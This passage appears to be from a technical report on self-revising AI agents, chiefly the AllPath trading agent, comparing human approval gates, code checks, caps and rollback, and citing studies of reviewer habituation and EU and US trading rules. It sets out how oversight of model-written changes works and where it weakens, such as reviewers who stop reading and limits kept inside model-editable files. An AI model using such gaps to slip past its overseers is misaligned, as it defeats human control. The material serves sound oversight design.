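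The bandits scored lower than the language model on all four tests. They had very little to learn from, because the system accepted at most two revisions in a run and the reward was almost always zero. Epsilon-greedy settled on the first strategy that earned a reward and used it in 27 of 30 rounds on the website test. UCB1 kept trying all three strategies. A language model can also learn from a failed revision by reading what went wrong, while these bandits receive only a numerical reward.

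The size of the gap is uncertain because each bandit had only one run per test. On mathematics, UCB1 used the three strategies almost equally, six, six and five times, yet scored 27 points less than the fixed rotation, so much of that difference must come from something other than how often it used each strategy. Two runs of the rotation on spreadsheets scored 45.7 and 52.1. The language model's results were steadier. Its four runs on mathematics averaged 65.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

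A poor choice by any of these bandits wastes a round but does not put a bad skill into use. Liu, Li and colleagues first compare each revision with the current skill on 36 to 48 examples. If the revision does better without too many new failures, they compare the two again on 119 to 240 other examples and accept it only if it raises the average score by at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the second comparison lowered the mathematics score from 65.9 to 40.3 and the spreadsheet score from 56.4 to 47.9.

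Such testing takes far more data than AEL's total of 140 training episodes. StraTune's budget was between 2,382 and 4,800 trial runs per test, and it usually accepted one or two revisions.

StraTune's comparisons measure only task success, so a revision that made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests could pass. A builder could add harmful requests to the examples and reject any revision that refuses fewer of them. With 20 such requests, AFlow's original workflow would have refused about seven and its final workflow about one, a large enough difference to reject the revision.

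## What human review adds and where to place it

A person who reviews a change can object for reasons that nobody thought of when writing the automatic tests. AllPath, a trading agent that revises its own rules, provides a detailed record of such objections because its operator first required human approval for changes and later removed that requirement.

### How AllPath revises its rules

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal agent that has traded since August 2026 in a paper account, which follows live market prices but holds no real money. The agent keeps each strategy in a short file containing the reason for the position and rules such as selling all Nvidia shares if the price falls below $170. During market hours, a program that uses no language model compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes.

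Each night, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day's trading. It can read market data, the portfolio and past records, but cannot place orders. It can change how the agent trades only by proposing a new version of a strategy file. The operator can also discuss changes in a chat, where another model drafts them.

A proposal takes effect only if it passes three checks in code. The current file must match, byte for byte, the version the model started from, so an old proposal cannot overwrite a newer change. The version number must go up, and the proposal may change only the reason and the rules.

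The last check prevents the agent from changing two other fields, which determine whether a rule may trade without approval and whether the program monitors the strategy at all. The agent can still move its own stop-loss price. A separate gate limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day. None of this code assesses whether a new rule is a good idea.

### With and without a human gate

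From 11 to 27 August, every proposal needed the operator's approval. The nightly review made six proposals, and the operator approved four and vetoed two. Both vetoed proposals had passed every code check. Some chip shares had risen too far for the agent's dip-buying rules to apply, so the model proposed buying closer to the market price. The operator thought the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to come down. The proposals did not mention that prices might fall.

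The vetoes may have been mistakes. Zhang does not report what the purchases would have earned, and the operator wrote down the reason from memory about two weeks after the second veto. The case shows that a person can contribute a belief that the agent lacks, but it does not show that the belief is right.

One of the approved proposals fixed a fault in a new Nvidia strategy. The strategy was meant to stop buying once the position reached 12% of the portfolio, so it allowed further purchases only while the position's weight was below 12. But the program measured weights as fractions, with 12% stored as 0.12, so the limit had no effect. The language model found this mismatch, which people might expect a human reviewer to catch, and the operator only had to approve the repair.

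From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the nightly proposals took effect without approval. The agent applied 56 revisions, 32 to the paper account and 24 to a second account that mirrors the operator's real holdings and never sends orders. The code checks rejected none of them. Each revision took effect within about two minutes, whereas the median was 8.8 hours when the operator had to approve revisions.

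All 56 revisions rewrote the reason for the position. Most also edited existing rules, and 16 added a total of 19 new rules. The operator later removed 11 of those new rules, a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 removals came from a single decision. On 31 August the agent added the same rule for selling options to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed it from all four. Because that eight-day gap is counted four times, it may largely explain the median.

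Zhang points out that removing a rule does not prove it was bad, because the operator may have reorganised the strategy for other reasons. Still, the operator never changed an edited condition back to its earlier value, so he or she seems to have objected more to new rules than to edits of existing ones.

The drafts from the chat still needed approval during this period. Of 57 drafts, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The operator had probably asked for most of these changes, so the high approval rate doesn't show whether the operator read the drafts carefully.

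A drawdown breaker was the main safeguard on automatic approval. If the account fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, later revisions would wait for manual approval until the operator reset the breaker. The account never fell that far, so the breaker remains untested. It would not have stopped trading or undone the revisions that led to the loss.

The comparison has limits. AllPath had one operator, who is also the paper's first author. The two periods were consecutive and had different market conditions. Only six proposals went through the gate in the first period. The agent revises short rules, which are much easier to read than Python classes like AEL's. A new version of a strategy completely replaces the old one, with no bandit deciding how often to use it. Zhang does not report the account's return and says the period was too short to support a claim about performance.

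### Failures that no revision caused

Zhang lists 20 incidents and defects. An independent reviewer, whose job was to try to make the system fail, found 13 before the code went into use. Six appeared in live operation, where the operator found three and code caught or contained the other three. The last entry is the decision to freeze the two fields.

The most instructive live failures came from errors in tracking strategies and orders, not from bad trading rules. Four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the program never checked their stop-losses, although every screen showed them as normal. In another case, the broker's reply reported success but contained no order number, and the agent recorded orders that did not exist and marked five single-use rules as used. The operator noticed the error while reading the agent's journal.

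In a third failure, the screen labeled the time when the agent submitted an order as the time of the trade, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours. Code only partly contained a fourth failure, in which a missing program prevented the agent from closing an options position for two and a half hours after it had sold the related shares.

The proposed rules were sound, so nobody could have found these faults by reading them. The operator found the first three by looking at the running system, and fixed them by changing what the system displays and accepts. Strategies that the program does not monitor now carry a permanent label, and a broker's reply without an order number now counts as an error. AEL needs similar signals for missing data.

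### What is lost when nobody reads the code

A reader can compare the code with what its owner wanted. Reading AEL's planner is enough to see that its rule for reducing a position can increase it. Language models can do part of this work, as the Nvidia repair shows, but Wang and colleagues' test of a judge shows that they do it unreliably. The owner also knows things that the written description leaves out.

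A person can also raise objections that the reward would reflect too late or not at all. A bandit could eventually learn whether buying chip shares near the market price pays off, but an industry cycle can last for years, and AEL's training covers only 35 trading days. The reward would never reflect that the owner may need the money next month or that a client may have ruled out certain companies.

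With a review gate, the reviewer also learns about new code before it is used. This helps even if the reviewer approves everything, because they know what to watch for and can connect an odd trade with a recent change. AEL can use a new retrieval policy for the next decision, so the owner may learn about it only from the results. In AllPath's automatic period, the options rule stayed in four strategies for eight days before the operator removed it.

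Finally, approval makes a named person responsible. After a loss, AEL's records could show which module set the portfolio's weights, but nobody decided that the module was fit to set them. An approver has a reason to ask questions about a module before it is used, provided they have enough time and the authority to refuse.

### The case for automatic admission

Review takes time, but the delay matters less for new code than for individual trades. AEL's new retrieval policy arrived with 56 training episodes left, and it would have missed only four of them if review had taken a full trading day. AllPath's longest wait was 80.7 hours, but it spanned a weekend, and the market was closed for most of that time.

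Approving each order causes delays that approving the rule once avoids. In AllPath, some rules sent their orders to the operator for approval, which often took between 20 minutes and two hours. The agent noted that the price of volatile shares could move past the rule's limit in that time. A rule for selling Micron shares above $1,050 sold them at $1,038, and a rule for buying below $1,030 bought at $1,034.

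The cost of human review is a better argument for automatic admission, but in a search on past data, a person needs to read only the program that will go into use. Half an hour of a programmer's time to read one class costs more than AEL's whole run, which costs $2.80. The searches in MadEvolve produced between 743 and 1,059 programs each, far too many for anyone to read carefully.

A person may not need to read the code if mistakes are easy to reverse. In a backtest, a bad module wastes only time, and staff can usually forward a support ticket that went to the wrong department. But they cannot take back a customer's private data once a tool has published it. The builder should therefore consider the worst thing a module could do, not just the harm a mistake usually does.

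Human review may also fail because the reviewer stops reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to take an action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

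These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The same page reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more encouraging. People may pay more attention when they are asked less often and the question concerns what they want done.

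Weaker evidence of the same problem comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written contributions to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Meanwhile, reviewers became less likely to approve human-written contributions to the same projects.

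Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became less careful, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have approved more of their work because it had improved. The link between more approvals and fewer comments also comes partly from how reviews were classified, because a review that only leaves comments counts as a non-approval. Even the later reviews ended in approval less than 40% of the time.

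Reviewers may also read the code without understanding it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence of correctness. A reviewer who did this with AEL's modules would be relying on little more than a check of the syntax tree, so the review would cause delay without adding information.

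A builder can design the approval screen to make the reviewer's job easier. AllPath's screen shows the model's reason for the change and the lines that differ from the current file. It recalculates the differences each time, so the operator sees what approval would do now. For a planner like AEL's, the screen could show a table of the weights that the old and new code give for a few typical scores. A reviewer would probably notice a larger position after a reversal much faster in that table than in the code.

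The builder can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally submitting a module with a known fault. A reviewer who approves several of these provides little protection. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

### Where to place the gate

A person can approve every change, approve only certain types of change, or step in later. The table compares five arrangements by what each would have done in AllPath. The last column covers the strategies nobody was monitoring and the orders that did not exist.

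| Arrangement | Two vetoed purchases | 11 rules later removed | Failures outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | Stopped both | Operator sees all 11 before use | Misses them |
| Approve new rules only | Stops both | Operator sees all 11 before use | Misses them |
| Run without effect first | Records what the agent would have bought | Shows how often each rule would have traded | May reveal the unmonitored strategies |
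| Cap the money or share of decisions | Makes the purchases smaller | Limits losses | Misses them |
| Review afterwards, with rollback | Acts after any purchase | Removed them after a median of eight days | Operator found both |

Requiring approval for every change would have given AllPath's operator about 11 nightly proposals a week to review during the automatic period. One person can read that many short rules. The operator would have seen all 11 unwanted rules in advance, but might still have approved some because their drawbacks may have become clear only later.

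**Approving by type of change** would have been more efficient. Only 16 of the 56 revisions added rules, and they contained all 11 rules that the operator later removed. Both vetoed proposals also added a purchase, so the operator would have seen those too. It would be sensible to also require approval for any edit that moves a stop-loss further from the market price, because it allows a larger loss. There were five such edits, so the operator would have read at most 21 of the 56 revisions.

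This policy fits AllPath's records partly because it was based on them, so it may do less well elsewhere. It is also harder to apply to Python, where a small edit can change everything a class does. A simpler division for AEL would require human approval for planners, which set the portfolio's weights, and admit retrieval policies once they pass behavioural tests. Under any division, a program should classify each change, because the model might label a major change as minor.

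**Running a new module without effect** means giving it live data and recording its decisions while an old module remains in control. This would take little effort in AEL. A week would provide 20 decisions, enough to reveal crashes, missing data or strange weights, but far too few to compare returns. In AllPath, such a trial would not have exposed the missing order number, because it would never have contacted the broker. A few weeks of prices also could not have settled the disagreement about the chip industry.

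A cap reduces the harm from a bad module even if nobody has noticed the problem. A harness could limit a new module to a small part of the portfolio, or to one decision a day, until a person has read it. The limit has to be outside the code the model writes. The faulty Nvidia limit was inside the strategy file, so a mistake in that file was enough to disable it. A cap is less useful when a single action can do all the damage, such as publishing a customer's records.

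**Reviewing afterwards**, as AllPath's operator did during the automatic period, keeps the agent fast, but the agent can make many decisions before the review. Eight days usually include about six trading days, or 24 of AEL's hourly episodes, nearly the length of its whole test. Restoring an old file also does not reverse trades made using the new one.

Rolling back a bad module is more complicated with a bandit and a memory store. Deleting the module leaves behind the memories from its episodes, and the language model may already have written other modules in response to that module's results. The harness should therefore label every memory and new module with the module that led to it, so a person can find and remove whatever depended on the bad one.

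These arrangements work well together. A new planner can run without its decisions taking effect while it waits for a reviewer, so the wait produces useful evidence. Once approved, it can start with a small part of the portfolio. Someone still needs to check the running system regularly, which is how AllPath's operator found the failures unrelated to the rules.

### What trading law requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires investment firms in the EU to have a person chosen by senior management authorise any "deployment or substantial update" of a trading algorithm that leads to the execution of orders. The firm must also have a method for testing that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, and must run those tests separately from its live systems. Before deployment, it must set limits on the number of assets traded, the size and number of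 orders, and the positions that the algorithm can build up.

The firm must record when each material change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A designated person must review each material change before it reaches the live system, as thoroughly as its size warrants. The UK kept these parts of the European Commission's text after leaving the EU, and they remain in the version its regulator updated in October 2025. The rules apply to firms, so they would not cover a private person experimenting with a paper account, as AllPath's operator was.

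Whether a new bandit arm needs authorisation depends on the meaning of "substantial update", which the articles on testing and authorisation do not define. In non-binding guidance from February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) uses the term for any change that could affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples of changes that may need new tests include altering how an algorithm determines price, timing or quantity, and retraining a machine-learning component.

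Under this definition, a new planner would almost certainly count, because it changes how much of each share the agent buys. The firm would need to authorise it before it joins the pool, because an order can follow directly the first time the bandit picks it. A new retrieval policy would probably count as well, because it changes what the model reads before setting quantities, and ESMA's definition covers any modification that may alter behaviour.

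A firm must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, and it cannot test a module that does not exist yet. The firm could reply that it had authorised the whole system, including the code generator and the bandit, and that adding modules is part of the system's normal operation. This argument is weak for AEL, where the model can write almost any planner that fits the interface. It would be stronger if the model could only choose settings within a range the firm had already tested.

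The bandit can also change the agent's behaviour without any new code. If one planner's share of decisions rises from 5% to 90%, the agent may trade very differently. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm could test each planner as if it made every decision, or authorise a maximum share for each one and stop the bandit from exceeding it.

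AEL has no step that would satisfy these rules, because nobody authorises new modules. The rules also require a record naming the person who made each change. Since a language model makes the changes in AEL, the firm would probably have to name whoever is responsible for the code generator. Approving only new rules would have worked well in AllPath but might not be enough for a firm, because editing the price in an existing rule changes when the agent trades.

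Having a person approve each order would probably not exempt the firm from the regulation's testing requirements. According to ESMA, a trader who approves orders before they go to market is still engaged in algorithmic trading if a computer determined the orders' price, timing or size. The regulation's introduction excludes an algorithm from the testing requirements only if it makes pure investment decisions and people execute its orders by non-automated means. AllPath's second account seems closer to meeting these conditions, because the operator places its orders by hand.

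The main US rule on access to stock markets regulates orders, not changes to algorithms. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR, *Title 17*).

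Rule 15c3-5 does not require a person to approve a new bandit arm, though other rules may apply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has separate guidance on supervising algorithmic trading. In its *Market Access Rule*, FINRA criticises firms that lack adequate procedures for approving changes to their limits during the day. A self-revising agent should therefore have no way to change the limits on its own orders.

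These limits would miss most faults in self-written code. They could block an order ten times too large, but AEL's planner could buy more of a falling share without exceeding any of them.
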